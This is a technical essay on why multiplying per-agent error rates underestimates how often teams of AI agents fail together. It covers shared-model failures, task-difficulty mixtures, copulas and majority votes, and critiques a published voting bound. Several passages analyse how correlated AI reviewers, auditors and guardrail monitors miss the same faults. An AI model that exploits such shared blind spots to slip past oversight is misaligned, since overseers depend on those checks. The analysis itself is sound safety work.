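# Why per-agent error certificates underestimate joint failure in cooperative multi-agent systems

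## What a per-agent certificate says and what it leaves out

A cooperative multi-agent system is a team of AI agents that work on one job under a common plan. Each agent observes its surroundings and acts on them to reach a goal. Some agents are large language models with software that gives them tools, memory and a way to send messages. Others are reinforcement-learning policies, which are controllers that engineers train, by rewarding good outcomes, to choose an action for each observation. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes an office team in which a human-resources agent processes a new hire, IT agents open the accounts and finance agents set up the payroll. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) expect trained policies to take over jobs in mobile networks such as tilting antennas and setting transmission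 power, often with several vendors' products in one network.

The obvious way to check such a team is to test and certify each agent separately. A per-agent certificate sets an upper limit, at a declared level of confidence, on the share of tasks that one agent fails, say 5%. If one agent's failure has no bearing on the other's, two such limits can be multiplied to give a limit on how often both agents fail on the same task, which here is 0.25%, or one task in 400. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes that assumption of independence as "routinely stated and rarely tested" in reliability calculations for agent teams.

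Agents that share a model, an input or a hard task often fail together, and multiplying their individual error rates then underestimates how often they all fail at once. This matters for redundant teams, which rely on one agent to correct another's mistake. When a single failure is enough to spoil the job, treating shared failures as independent instead overestimates how often the team fails.

### Certifying one agent

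On each task, every agent makes a contribution, such as an action, a message, or an answer. Together these contributions form the team's joint action, and each agent's contribution is one coordinate of it. An agent deviates, or fails, when its coordinate differs from what its specification or the team plan requires on that task.

Testers have to define failure before they can measure how often it happens. GS and colleagues ran one policy through 10,000 episodes of a simulated driving task. It completed the task in every episode but broke the safety limit in 1,952 of them. Its failure rate is zero if failure means not completing the task, and nearly 20% if it means breaking the safety limit.

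An agent's marginal failure rate (or per-coordinate failure rate) is the probability ε that it fails on a task, regardless of what the other agents do. Testers can't observe ε directly, so they run N tasks, count k failures, and allow for chance, since an agent with no failures in a few dozen tasks may still fail occasionally.

The usual allowance is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. Testers choose a small probability δ, and the bound is the failure rate p at which k or fewer failures in N tests would have probability δ. The confidence in the bound is 1 − δ. With no failures, (1 − p)^N = δ, so p = 1 − δ^(1/N). For 45 tests and δ = 0.1, this gives 4.99%. In other words, an agent that really fails on 5% of tasks would get through 45 tests without a failure about one time in ten (0.95^45 ≈ 0.099). If the sample contains failures, testers need more tests to certify the same limit.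 GS and colleagues calculate that certifying a 5% limit at 90% confidence takes 77 tests with one failure, 306 with ten, and 2,275 with a hundred, at which point the observed failure rate is 4.4%.

The certificate carries two percentages. The 5% is a limit on the agent's failure rate, which whoever deploys the agent sets according to the risk they will accept. The 90% describes the test procedure. If testers repeated the whole procedure many times, the bound would fall below the true failure rate in at most one repetition in ten. *AgentAssay* (2026), which covers tests of language-model agents, expresses the same guarantee as a cap on the chance that an agent below the required pass rate gets a "pass" anyway. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) lists this dependence on a chosen confidence among the method's limitations. Raising the confidence from 90% to 99%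 doubles the number of clean tests required, from 45 to 90, but doesn't make the agent more reliable.

The bound also presumes that the tests are independent draws from the kind of task that the agent will meet in use. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) accordingly ties its bounds, from 1,000 trials each, to a named distribution of conditions. Running the same few tasks again and again is a poor substitute, as Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, acknowledge about their own experiment. They had three language models read the official hazard statements for a chemical off an image of a web page, with nine chemicals and ten runs per chemical for each model. Of the 270 calls, 267 were usable, and they put the effective sample size somewhere between 9 and 267. One of the models failed in seven runs, all of them on a single chemical.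 Those seven failures may amount to one piece of evidence. (A task that trips one agent ten times over may well trip its teammates too, which is where the trouble with multiplying begins.)

### When does the team fail?

A failure rule specifies which combinations of agent failures make the team fail. The example from here on is a team of three agents, A, B and C, each of which fails on exactly 5% of tasks. Treating these rates as known separates sampling error from the question of how often the agents fail on the same task.

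Suppose first that the three are the human-resources, IT and finance agents from the office case. The job fails if any one of them does, because a new employee cannot properly start without a login or a salary. A team that fails if any agent fails is called a series team.

By contrast, all three chemical readers see the same page, and a voting step keeps each hazard statement that a majority of them report. The team can therefore fail only if at least two readers fail. Even then it may not, because, as Tunctürk and colleagues point out, the vote goes statement by statement. If two readers each miss a different statement, both statements still get two votes. Counting every double failure as a team failure is therefore slightly conservative.

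If the three agents instead review a software change and any one of them can block it, a faulty change gets through only if all three miss the fault. The voters and the reviewers are both redundant teams, which fail only if all agents, or enough of them, fail. Bhardwaj and colleagues call the voting arrangement a quorum and use "parallel" only for a team in which one success is enough.

Joint failure means that two or more agents fail on the same task. The probability that at least two agents fail can be very different from the probability that all of them fail, even in the same team, so a figure for joint failure is of little use unless it is labeled as one or the other.

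### One pair of rates, two very different teams

In this example, which leaves out C for now, A and B attempt the same 10,000 tasks and each fails on 500. The table shows two ways those failures could be distributed across the tasks.

| Number of tasks out of 10,000 | Independent failures | Fully shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 25 | 500 |
| Only A fails | 475 | 0 |
| Only B fails | 475 | 0 |
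| Neither fails | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| A's failures in total | 500 | 500 |
| B's failures in total | 500 | 500 |

The per-agent certificates cover only the two bottom rows, which are identical in both columns. In the top row, both agents fail on 0.25% of tasks if their failures are independent and on 5%, twenty times as many, if they share every failure. In the right-hand column, B is worthless as a backup for A because it fails on exactly the same tasks. An operator who had planned for one double failure in 400 tasks would see one in 20. The gap widens when C is included, since all three agents fail on 0.0125% of tasks (one in 8,000) if their failures are independent, but still on 5% if they share every failure.

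The 0.25% is the independence product, which is the marginal rates multiplied together. When agents fail together more often than that, their failures are positively dependent, and in the extreme case they share every failure. Negative dependence is also possible, at least in theory. If none of A's 500 failures coincided with any of B's 500, the pair would never fail together.

Testing each agent alone cannot show which column describes a given pair. A million tests of A would measure A's failure rate very precisely but would not show how B does on the tasks that A gets wrong. To find that out, testers have to run both agents on the same tasks and record both results for each task. The share of tasks on which both fail is the pair's co-failure rate. Two laboratories that each certify one agent on their own test set cannot calculate this rate afterwards, however careful they were.

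### Three gaps between the certificates and a claim about the team

A joint certificate bounds the probability that the team as a whole fails under its failure rule, and states the assumptions behind the bound. As Reid and colleagues write, "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". A set of per-agent certificates falls short of a joint certificate in three ways. The agents' failures may coincide, deviations that are harmless individually may be harmful in combination, and the certificates may not all hold at once, even if each is sound by itself.

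Agents fail together more often than they would by chance when their failures have a common cause, meaning one event or condition that makes several of them fail. The most familiar is a shared model. Bhardwaj and colleagues note that an agent checking another's writing is very often the same model with a different prompt, so it has the same blind spots. Reid and colleagues call the resulting failure of a whole team "monoculture collapse". *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) warns that in its own design for deploying agents, a single language model behind all three layers can make all three fail together. A shared input can also be a common cause. Three copies of the last agent in a pipeline cannot correct an error that an earlier stage passed to all of them.

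Agents can also fail together because some tasks are hard for all of them. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) reports tests of language models on "theory of mind", the ability to work out what a teammate knows or intends. Copies of one model failed together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. Most of this association came from shared difficulty, which remains when a team mixes different models. Replacing one reviewer with another company's model therefore removes one common cause of failure but may leave a larger one in place.

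Harmful combinations are a separate problem because they can arise even when each agent's certificate is perfectly accurate. Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove this in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* with a pair of toy agents. The first sends a number to the second and stops. The second runs a dangerous program if it receives that number and otherwise stops at once. Each agent is safe on every input when it runs alone, but the pair is unsafe on every input. This construction is artificial. In a milder case, two purchasing agents may each overspend by an amount that the budget can absorb, but exhaust it if both do so in the same week. A certificate that treats a small overspend as acceptable would pass both agents.

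Confidence that several certificates all hold can also be lower than confidence in each one. At 90% confidence, each of the three certificates for A, B and C has up to a 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong can therefore reach 30%, and confidence that all three limits hold may be as low as 70%. Adding the chances in this way gives the union bound, which needs no assumption about how the tests relate to one another. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses it for the same reason, to certify many candidate prompts for a monitoring model at once. To claim 90% confidence for the whole set, a tester can divide δ by three, which raises the number of clean runs needed per agent from 45 to 67.

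Correcting for multiple noise settings can change whether a policy is certified. In one setting, a driving policy tested by GS and colleagues failed in 460 of 10,000 episodes (4.6%). They wanted their bounds to hold across nine settings at once, which raised the bound for this setting to 5.1%, so the policy was not certified. Calculated for this setting alone at 90% confidence, the bound is about 4.9%, and the policy would have passed.

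GS and colleagues certify one policy at a time and leave teams of interacting policies to future work. Their correction, if applied to A, B and C, would make the three 5% limits trustworthy as a set. It would not help determine which column of the table applies, because two agents known to fail on exactly 5% of tasks each can still fail together on anywhere from 0% to 5% of tasks.

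## Models of independent and correlated deviation

On any task, A, B and C can produce eight patterns: nobody fails, one agent fails alone (three ways), two fail (three ways), or all three fail. A joint law assigns a probability to each pattern. The certificates give three equations, one for each agent's total failure probability of 5%, and the requirement that the eight probabilities add up to 1 gives a fourth. Four equations aren't enough to determine eight probabilities, so an analyst who wants a number for joint failure has to add an assumption about why agents fail. The choice matters because two laws that fit the same certificates can differ by a factor of 400 in how often all three agents fail.

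### What the individual rates allow

If three agents each fail independently with probability 0.05, all three fail with probability 0.05³ = 0.000125, or on one task in 8,000. Exactly two fail with probability 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 = 0.007125, since there are three possible pairs. At least two therefore fail with probability 0.007125 + 0.000125 = 0.00725, so a majority vote would fail on about one task in 138.

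Without independence, the individual failure rates only set limits on the probability that all three agents fail. Limits of this kind are named after Boole, Fréchet and Hoeffding. The probability can't exceed the smallest individual rate, 0.05, which it reaches if the agents share every failure. It falls to 0 if no two agents ever fail on the same task.

The probability that at least two agents fail is at most 0.075. Over 10,000 tasks the three agents have 1,500 failures in total, and each task on which at least two fail accounts for at least two of those failures, so there can be at most 750 such tasks. This limit is reached when only A and B fail on 250 tasks, only A and C on another 250, and only B and C on another 250. Each agent still has exactly 500 failures.

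A majority vote among three agents does worst when their failures come strictly in pairs. Two wrong votes are enough to make the majority wrong, so every wrong vote counts and the majority fails on 750 tasks. If the agents are identical and share all 500 failures, the third wrong vote on each task changes nothing, and the majority fails on only those 500.

Salako (2025), in *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds*, proves the general result for "at least k of n" by rearranging an arbitrary joint distribution step by step without ever lowering the probability of that event. One step redistributes failures from tasks on which all three agents fail to tasks on which exactly two do, as in the move from 500 to 750. The formula also covers unequal failure rates, for which half the total can be too high a limit. If A and B each fail on 1% of tasks and C on 5%, half the total is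 3.5%, but every double failure must involve A or B, so the limit is 2%. *Tree Bounds for Sums of Bernoulli Random Variables* (2019) credits the general result to Rüger (1978) and Morgenstern (1980).

Testing the agents in pairs narrows the range without closing it. A task on which all three fail counts towards all three pairs, so

P(at least two fail) = (sum of the three pair rates) − 2 × P(all three fail).

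Suppose testers run every pair of agents on the same tasks, and each pair fails together on exactly 0.0025 of them, as independence predicts. All three agents could still fail together with any probability from 0 to 0.0025, and the upper limit is twenty times what independence predicts. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (2020) derives the corresponding limits for larger groups.

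### A cause that defeats every agent at once

The simplest model of positive dependence is the common-source mixture. With probability ρ, a single draw decides the outcome for every agent, and that draw is a failure with probability ε. With probability 1 − ρ, each agent gets a draw of its own. Either way an agent fails with probability ε, so its certificate stays true. The probability that all n agents fail is

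ρε + (1 − ρ)εⁿ.

For the running example with ρ = 0.2, the probability that all three fail is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.000125 = 0.0101, about 81 times the independence product. Nearly all of it comes from the shared draw. The probability that at least two fail is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.00725 = 0.0158, only about twice the independent figure. An operator who wrongly assumes independence therefore underestimates the failure probability by a much larger factor for the three reviewers than for the three voters.

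In this model ρ is also the correlation between any two agents' failures, which equals (P(both fail) − ε²) / (ε(1 − ε)). It is 0 when agents fail independently and 1 when they share every failure. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, use the mixture to predict when layers of voting agents beat a single agent with the same computing budget. They chose it because it reproduces a correlation that testers can estimate and keeps the algebra manageable, but they acknowledge that the dependence in real systems may be too complex for one coefficient to describe.

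Reliability engineers use a similar model, the beta-factor model, which starts from failures instead of tasks. Here β is the share of an agent's failures that come from a common cause. If β is 10%, a common event that makes every agent fail occurs with probability 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. On the remaining tasks, each agent fails independently with probability q = (0.05 − 0.005) / (1 − 0.005) ≈ 0.0452, which keeps its overall failure rate at 5%. All three then fail with probability 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0452³ ≈ 0.0051, about 41 times the product 0.05³. The correlation is β(1 − q), or about 0.095. When failures are rare, β and ρ are almost equal, and in both models the probability that all agents fail is roughly that value times ε.

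Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply the beta factor to AI systems that audit other AI systems. They list the components shared by the auditor and the audited system, such as the model family, alignment data, tools, guardrails and hosting. Each shared component c has some probability γ of making both sides miss a fault, and the chance that at least one of them does so is one minus the product of all the (1 − γ) terms. Removing a shared component can therefore only lower the correlation, which gives them a principled way to rank auditors by independence. However, they declare rather than measure the β of 0.90 that they use for an auditor from the same model family. In the running example, using β = 0.90 raises the probability that all three agents fail from 0.0051 to 0.045, so the reliability of the result depends heavily on the guess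 for β.

The model also misses some shared failures when agents differ in quality. Tunctürk and colleagues, who take the beta factor from the functional-safety standard IEC 61508-6, set the shared part to a fraction of the strongest agent's failure rate. For their three chemical readers, and with a voting step that never fails, raising that fraction from 0 to 1 moved the team's estimated failure range only from 3.5–6.1% to 3.5–7.1%. This small change is not very reassuring, because the strongest reader hardly ever failed, which left little failure for all three to share. The model has no term for a cause that defeats just the two weaker readers, even though their failures are enough to lose the vote.

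*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) models a common cause that makes each reviewer more likely to fail, but not certain to. Given the fault, the reviewers fail independently at the higher rate. In its simulation of a two-out-of-three vote on 450 unsafe tasks, a shared derivation fault raised the failure rates of two reviewers to about 86%. The vote failed on 94% of the tasks, compared with 1.3% without the fault. Majority voting increases the error rate when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

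### Tasks that are hard for every agent

Agents can fail together without sharing any component at all. Let θ be the probability that an agent fails on one particular task. Suppose that 90% of tasks are easy, with θ = 0.01, and 10% are hard, with θ = 0.41. The average is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.41 = 0.05, so all three certificates hold. Suppose also that the agents are completely independent once the task is given. The probability that all three fail is nevertheless

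0.9 × 0.01³ + 0.1 × 0.41³ ≈ 0.0069,

about 55 times the independence product. The hard tasks contribute practically all of it.

For three agents, the independence product cubes the average failure rate, but the true probability of joint failure is the average of the cubed per-task failure rates. This average is larger because cubing exaggerates the differences between tasks. In general, Jensen's inequality gives E[θⁿ] ≥ (E[θ])ⁿ, where E denotes the average over tasks. The two sides are equal for n ≥ 2 only if every task is equally hard. For two agents, the co-failure rate exceeds ε² by the variance of θ.

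Eckhardt and Lee developed this argument in 1985 for software that separate teams write to the same specification in the hope that the versions will not share bugs. Knight and Leveson tested 27 such versions, which, as Ghanem and Al-Bander recount, failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Coding agents show the same pattern. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) ran 48 agent-written versions on a million inputs and found 429 inputs on which at least two failed, compared with about 115 expected from the individual failure rates under independence.

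Littlewood and Miller generalized the theory in 1989 by letting the difficulty of each task depend on the development method. The co-failure rate of A and B is then the product of their failure rates plus the covariance of their difficulty levels across tasks, which can be negative. For example, if each agent fails with probability 0.41 on hard tasks and 0.01 on easy ones, and 10% of tasks are hard only for A while a different 10% are hard only for B, the pair fails together with probability 0.8 × 0.01² + 0.2 × 0.41 × 0.01 = 0.0009. Independence predicts 0.0025. In theory, then, diverse agents can fail together less often than independence predicts, but only if they differ in which tasks they find difficult.

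An inventory of shared components does not account for joint failures caused by hard inputs. Ghanem and Al-Bander's model sets the correlation to zero when two systems share nothing, but they acknowledge that this is an assumption, since reviewers with no common component still miss the same hard inputs. We can only find out how much task difficulty varies for existing models by measuring it.

### The Gaussian copula and very rare failures

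Real tasks don't come in two grades of difficulty. The one-factor Gaussian copula replaces the two grades with a continuous scale. For each task, every agent j receives a hidden score

Zⱼ = √r · U + √(1 − r) · ξⱼ,

where U is a standard normal variable common to all agents and ξⱼ is a standard normal variable that belongs to agent j alone. U represents how easy the task is, and ξⱼ how well that agent happens to cope. The agent fails if its score falls below a threshold, which for a 5% failure rate is −1.645. The threshold controls how often each agent fails, and r, the correlation of the scores, controls how strongly the agents move together, so an analyst can set the two separately. Once U is known, the agents are independent, which makes the copula another difficulty mixture.

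The score correlation r differs from the failure correlation ρ. At a 5% failure rate, r = 0.5 produces a failure correlation of only about 0.20. This matches the common-source mixture with ρ = 0.2, so the two models can be compared at about the same failure correlation. In every row of the table, each agent fails on 5% of tasks.

| Joint law for A, B and C | All three fail | At least two fail | Correlation of any two agents' failures |
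|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 0.000125 | 0.00725 | 0 |
| Beta-factor model, β = 10% | 0.0051 | 0.0109 | 0.10 |
| Common-source mixture, ρ = 0.2 | 0.0101 | 0.0158 | 0.20 |
| Gaussian copula, r = 0.5 | 0.0050 | 0.0267 | 0.20 |
| Easy and hard tasks | 0.0069 | 0.0369 | 0.30 |
| Every failure shared | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Failures only in pairs | 0 | 0.075 | 0.47 |

The copula and the common-source mixture give the same failure rate for each agent and, to two decimals, the same correlation. Under the copula, all three agents fail together about half as often as under the mixture, but a majority fails about 1.7 times as often. Which model is more pessimistic therefore depends on whether the system fails when a majority of agents fail or only when all three do.

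Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, fitted a Gaussian copula to twelve language models that answered 8,366 true-or-false queries built from medical exam questions. They set the score correlation for each pair of models to match the pair's co-failure rate, and the average correlation was 0.55. The simulated distribution of the number of models wrong on the same query also closely followed the real one, which is a more demanding check. The models got between 17% and 34% of the queries wrong, so this is decent evidence for the copula where failures are common, but little evidence for it where they occur once in a thousand tasks.

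The weakness of the Gaussian copula at such low rates is that the rarer failures are, the less A's failure implies about B, until in the limit it implies nothing. Suppose r = 0.5 and A's score is right at the failure threshold. The best guess for B's score is half of A's. With a 5% failure rate, the threshold is −1.645 and the guess for B is −0.82, which is 0.82 short of failing. With a 0.1% failure rate, the threshold is −3.09 and the guess for B is −1.55, which is 1.55 short. The random spread around the guess is the same in both cases, so B is less likely to fail in the second.

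Under the common-source mixture, B's chance of failing when A fails never drops below ρ. At a 5% failure rate, that chance is about 24% under both the mixture and the copula. At 0.1%, it is still 20% under the mixture, or one double failure in 5,000 tasks, but only about 5% under the copula, or one in roughly 18,000. If the main danger is an outage or a corrupted input that makes every agent fail, a certificate based on a copula fitted to everyday errors and extrapolated to rare ones will underestimate joint failure.

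### Why adding agents stops helping

Only the second term of the common-source mixture formula, ρε + (1 − ρ)εⁿ, depends on the number of agents. With ρ = 0.2 and ε = 0.05, the probability that all agents fail is 0.0120 for two agents, 0.0101 for three and 0.010005 for four, and it cannot fall below ρε = 0.01. The fourth agent requires as many resources as the third but lowers the probability by less than 0.0001.

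The beta-factor model has the same kind of floor at βε, here 0.005. Ghanem and Al-Bander conclude that one auditor with no shared components can outperform an unlimited panel whose members share components. In the example, adding one such auditor with a 5% miss rate lowers the joint miss probability to 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The advantage holds if the new auditor's miss rate is below β and hard tasks don't reintroduce the correlation.

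For majority votes, Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, prove a result about committees of AI evaluators that decide whether a piece of work deserves payment. Every evaluator errs with the same probability e, below one half, and every pair has error correlation ρ. The share of wrong votes then varies as much as it would in a committee of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent evaluators. With ρ = 0.2 this effective size is 2.1 for three evaluators and can't exceed five, however many join.

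The effective size gives an upper bound on majority error. The variance σ² of the share of wrong votes is e(1 − e) divided by the effective size. Cantelli's inequality, which limits the probability that a quantity exceeds its mean by a given amount, then bounds the probability of a wrong majority by σ² / (σ² + (½ − e)²). For e = 0.05 and ρ = 0.2, this bound is 0.099 with three evaluators and approaches 0.045 as the committee grows. It is useless for three evaluators, because the individual error rates alone give a bound of 0.075, but it is the tighter of the two from five evaluators on.

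For the lower bound, they construct a committee from the common-source mixture whose majority errs with probability at least ρe, or 0.01 here, at any size. Anyone who knows only e and ρ therefore cannot certify an error below ρe by adding evaluators, though particular committees may do better. In the example with easy and hard tasks, each agent fails a hard task only 41% of the time, so the majority of a large enough committee would get it right. The error falls slowly, from 3.7% of tasks with three agents to 2.7% with eleven. If each agent failed hard tasks 60% of the time, adding voters would make a wrong verdict on those tasks more likely. As a committee grows very large, its error rate approaches the share of tasks on which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. In the Gaussian copula with r = 0.5 that share is also 1%, and Turkmen and colleagues prove that no method of combining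 the answers can get below it.

The effective size describes the spread of the vote and is not suited to calculating the chance of joint failure. Treating three correlated agents as 2.1 independent ones and raising 0.05 to that power gives about 0.0016 for the probability that all three fail, while the common-source mixture gives 0.0101.

Sun and colleagues also tested real committees on 120 answers, 72 of which human raters had marked as not good enough. Majority committees of one, three, five and seven members, drawn from eight language models, wrongly approved a median of 44 to 45 of those 72. Correlation could explain why larger committees did no better, but so could weak individual voters. Five of the eight models individually approved more than half of the poor answers, which violates the condition that e be below one half. Sun and colleagues note that separating the two explanations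 would require a comparison with independent votes that have the same approval rates.

### The Six Sigma Agent bound

In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) make a much more ambitious claim for voting, with a target of 3.4 defects per million, a manufacturing standard. Their system, from the company Lyzr, breaks a job into small actions, runs each action several times on different language models and takes the majority answer. They count the system as failing when at least half of the samples are wrong, which for three samples means at least two. If errors are independent and each sample has a 5% chance of being wrong, five samples reduce the failure probability to 0.00116, and thirteen meet the target.

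They also address correlated errors. Their theorem covers any group of agents with pairwise correlation ρ and states that the system's error is at most

(1 − ρ) × (error under independence) + ρε.

The proof, though, calculates the error only for the common-source mixture, in which all agents share a single outcome with probability ρ and are otherwise independent. The formula is exact for this distribution, but it isn't a bound for other distributions with the same correlation.

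The clearest example is the distribution in which failures come only in pairs. It puts probability 0.025 on each of the three patterns with exactly two failures and 0.925 on no failure. Every agent fails on 5% of tasks, and every pair fails together on 2.5%, so the correlation is (0.025 − 0.0025) / 0.0475 ≈ 0.47. The formula then bounds the majority error at 0.53 × 0.00725 + 0.47 × 0.05 ≈ 0.028, but the actual majority error is 0.075. Patel and colleagues assume that agents rarely make the same mistake, so that wrong answers split the vote, but wrong votes cannot split on a yes-or-no question, which has only one wrong answer.

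The formula also underestimates the majority error in cases more realistic than agents failing strictly in pairs. With the easy and hard tasks, where the correlation is 0.30, it gives 0.020, while the true majority error is 0.037. With the Gaussian copula, it gives 0.016, while the true value is 0.027. By the identity for "at least two fail", for given pair rates, the probability of a wrong majority falls as the probability that all three agents fail rises. The common-source mixture concentrates shared failures in tasks on which all three agents fail, so it makes the majority error look too low.

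Patel and colleagues also miscalculate how much correlation the system can tolerate. They calculate that eleven agents with 5% error rates would still meet the target at a correlation of about 0.99, but their own formula includes the term ρε and so gives an error of nearly 5% at that correlation. The correct solution for ρ is one minus the expression they print. Eleven agents miss the target even with independent errors (5.8 defects per million), and thirteen meet it only up to a correlation of about 0.00005.

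Their measured correlations are far larger, at about 0.42 for repeated runs of one model, 0.18 with varied sampling temperature and 0.08 across model families. At 0.08, their formula predicts about 4,000 defects per million, over a thousand times the 3.4 they report from three business applications. The reported figure is possible, because some joint distributions with a correlation of 0.08 produce no majority errors at all. But neither the theorem nor the correlation supports it, and directly confirming a rate of a few defects per million requires checking millions of actions.

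## When shared failures make a team less safe and when they make it safer

Two agents that each fail on 20% of 10,000 tasks produce 4,000 failures between them. Sharing failures leaves that total unchanged but concentrates them in fewer tasks. If the agents fail independently, both fail on 400 tasks (4%) and at least one fails on 3,600 (36%). If they share every failure, both fail on the same 2,000 tasks, so the share of tasks where both fail rises to 20% and the share where at least one fails drops to 20%.

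*Smart Alone, Blind Together* uses these numbers to show that the same dependence can hurt one team and help another. With dependence, a team that needs only one working agent fails on 20% of tasks instead of 4%, and a team that needs both fails on 20% instead of 36%.

### Positive association

For two agents, the direction of the error depends on the covariance of their failures, which is the probability that both fail minus the product of their failure rates. By definition, then,

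P(both fail) = ε₁ε₂ + covariance.

The probability that at least one fails is ε₁ + ε₂ − P(both fail), and so

P(at least one fails) = [1 − (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂)] − covariance.

The first term on each right-hand side is the value under independence. A positive covariance raises the probability that both agents fail and lowers the probability that at least one fails by the same amount. In the example with full sharing, the covariance is 0.20 − 0.04 = 0.16, so the first probability rises from 4% to 20% and the second falls from 36% to 20%.

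Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, works through a less extreme case, using the average correlation of 0.298 that Li measured between two stages of an intrusion-detection pipeline. In the pipeline, a language model first classifies network traffic and then identifies the type of attack. If each stage fails on 5% of inputs, at least one fails on 8.3%, compared with 9.75% under independence. Both fail on 1.67%, nearly seven times the 0.25% expected under independence. The pipeline needs both stages to be right, so the correlation helps it. The correlation would hurt a system that used the two stages as backups for each other, although Li did not test such a system.

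With three or more agents, the condition that fixes the direction is positive association. Take any two quantities that an extra failure can raise but never lower, such as "A fails" and "the number of failures among B and C". The agents' failures are positively associated if every such pair of quantities has a covariance of zero or more. Two inequalities follow:

P(at least one fails) ≤ 1 − (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂)…(1 − εₙ)

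P(all fail) ≥ ε₁ε₂…εₙ.

The proof repeats the two-agent argument, adding one agent at a time. An extra failure can only make it more likely that B and C both fail, so this event has non-negative covariance with A's failure. The probability that all three fail is therefore at least ε₁ × P(B and C both fail), which is at least ε₁ε₂ε₃. Applying the same steps to successes shows that the probability of no failure is at least the product of the success rates, which is the first inequality.

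Failures are positively associated when they result from independent causes and no cause pushes one agent towards failure while pushing another away from it. An outage, a corrupted input and a task that is hard for everyone all meet this condition, as do the common-source mixture, the beta-factor model and the Gaussian copula with a non-negative score correlation. Tasks that are hard for A but unusually easy for B violate it.

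Positive correlation between every pair of agents' failures is a weaker condition, and it doesn't determine whether shared failures make the team safer or less safe. Li proves this with three agents that each fail half the time. Every pair fails together on 27% of tasks, more than the 25% expected under independence. The table shows two distributions that fit these figures.

| Share of tasks | First distribution | Second distribution | Independence |
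|---|---|---|---|
| No agent fails | 27% | 4% | 12.5% |
| Exactly one fails | 0% | 69% | 37.5% |
| Exactly two fail | 69% | 0% | 37.5% |
| All three fail | 4% | 27% | 12.5% |

If the three agents failed independently, at least one would fail on 87.5% of tasks and all three would fail on 12.5%. In the first distribution, these figures are 73% and 4%, so a series team, which fails when any agent fails, and a fully redundant team, which fails only when all three do, both fail less often than they would under independence. In the second distribution, the figures are 96% and 27%, so both teams fail more often. Neither distribution is positively associated.

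### How much a team can gain or lose

Each agent in the running example fails on 5% of tasks. Adding a series team to the example shows how unevenly shared failures affect team safety.

| The team fails if | Independent failures | Common-source mixture, ρ = 0.2 | Every failure shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| any agent fails | 14.3% | 12.4% | 5% |
| at least two fail | 0.73% | 1.6% | 5% |
| all three fail | 0.0125% | 1.0% | 5% |

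Full sharing makes the series team fail about a third as often, but it makes the team with two backups fail 400 times as often. Sharing can cut the failure rate of a series team of n agents by at most a factor of n, because the team can't fail less often than its worst agent. The factor by which sharing can raise a redundant team's failure rate has no such limit, and it grows as the individual agents get better. At a failure rate of 1% per agent, full sharing would make all three agents fail together 10,000 times as often as independence predicts.

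### Overlapping and compounding damage

Many teams can partly succeed. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* extends the result to graded losses by using how much loss one more failure adds. Its theorem concerns a coordinator's wrong beliefs about teammates, but the mathematics applies to any set of yes-or-no failures.

Damage overlaps when an extra failure reduces the team's benefit less if other agents have already failed, and it compounds when the extra failure reduces the benefit more. As a function of which agents fail, the benefit is supermodular if damage overlaps and submodular if it compounds. When failures are positively associated, the team's expected benefit is at least as high as under independent failures if damage overlaps, and at most as high if it compounds.

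If the loss depends only on how many agents fail, we can tell which case applies by writing down the loss for zero, one, two and three failures and comparing the steps:

- A series team loses 0, 1, 1, 1. The steps are 1, 0, 0. They shrink, so damage overlaps.
- A team that fails only if all three agents fail loses 0, 0, 0, 1. The steps are 0, 0, 1. They grow, so damage compounds.
- A team that pays the same price for every failure loses 0, 1, 2, 3. The steps are equal, and dependence has no effect on the expected loss.

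Losses of 0, 1, 4, 9 also compound, even though the first failure already does some harm.

A job can contain both kinds of damage. Three agents might check each other's reports and also share a login service that locks everyone out if any of them misuses it. Shared failures then reduce the number of lockouts but let more bad reports through, and the net effect depends on how harmful a lockout is compared with a bad report. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* predicted that shared errors would help on balance in the card game Hanabi when one mistake could end the game, but the two effects cancelled out.

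An operator may require agents to meet a minimum accuracy before deploying them as a team. If the operator calculates this minimum by assuming that agents fail independently, it will be too strict where damage overlaps, keeping useful teams out of service, and too lenient where damage compounds, allowing harmful teams into service.

### Majority votes

A majority vote among three agents has a loss of 0 if at most one agent fails and 1 if two or three fail. The second failure adds more loss than the first, which is compounding, but the third adds none, which is overlap. Because both effects occur, the theorem doesn't determine whether shared failures make majority votes safer or less safe.

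With independent voters, the majority is wrong with probability 3ε² − 2ε³. If the voters share every failure they act as one voter, and the majority is wrong with probability ε. The first value minus the second is

ε(1 − ε)(2ε − 1),

which is negative when ε is below one half and positive when it is above. At ε = 0.05, full sharing raises the error from 0.00725 to 0.05. At ε = 0.6, it lowers the error from 0.648 to 0.600. Full sharing cancels the effect of voting, whether that effect was good or bad.

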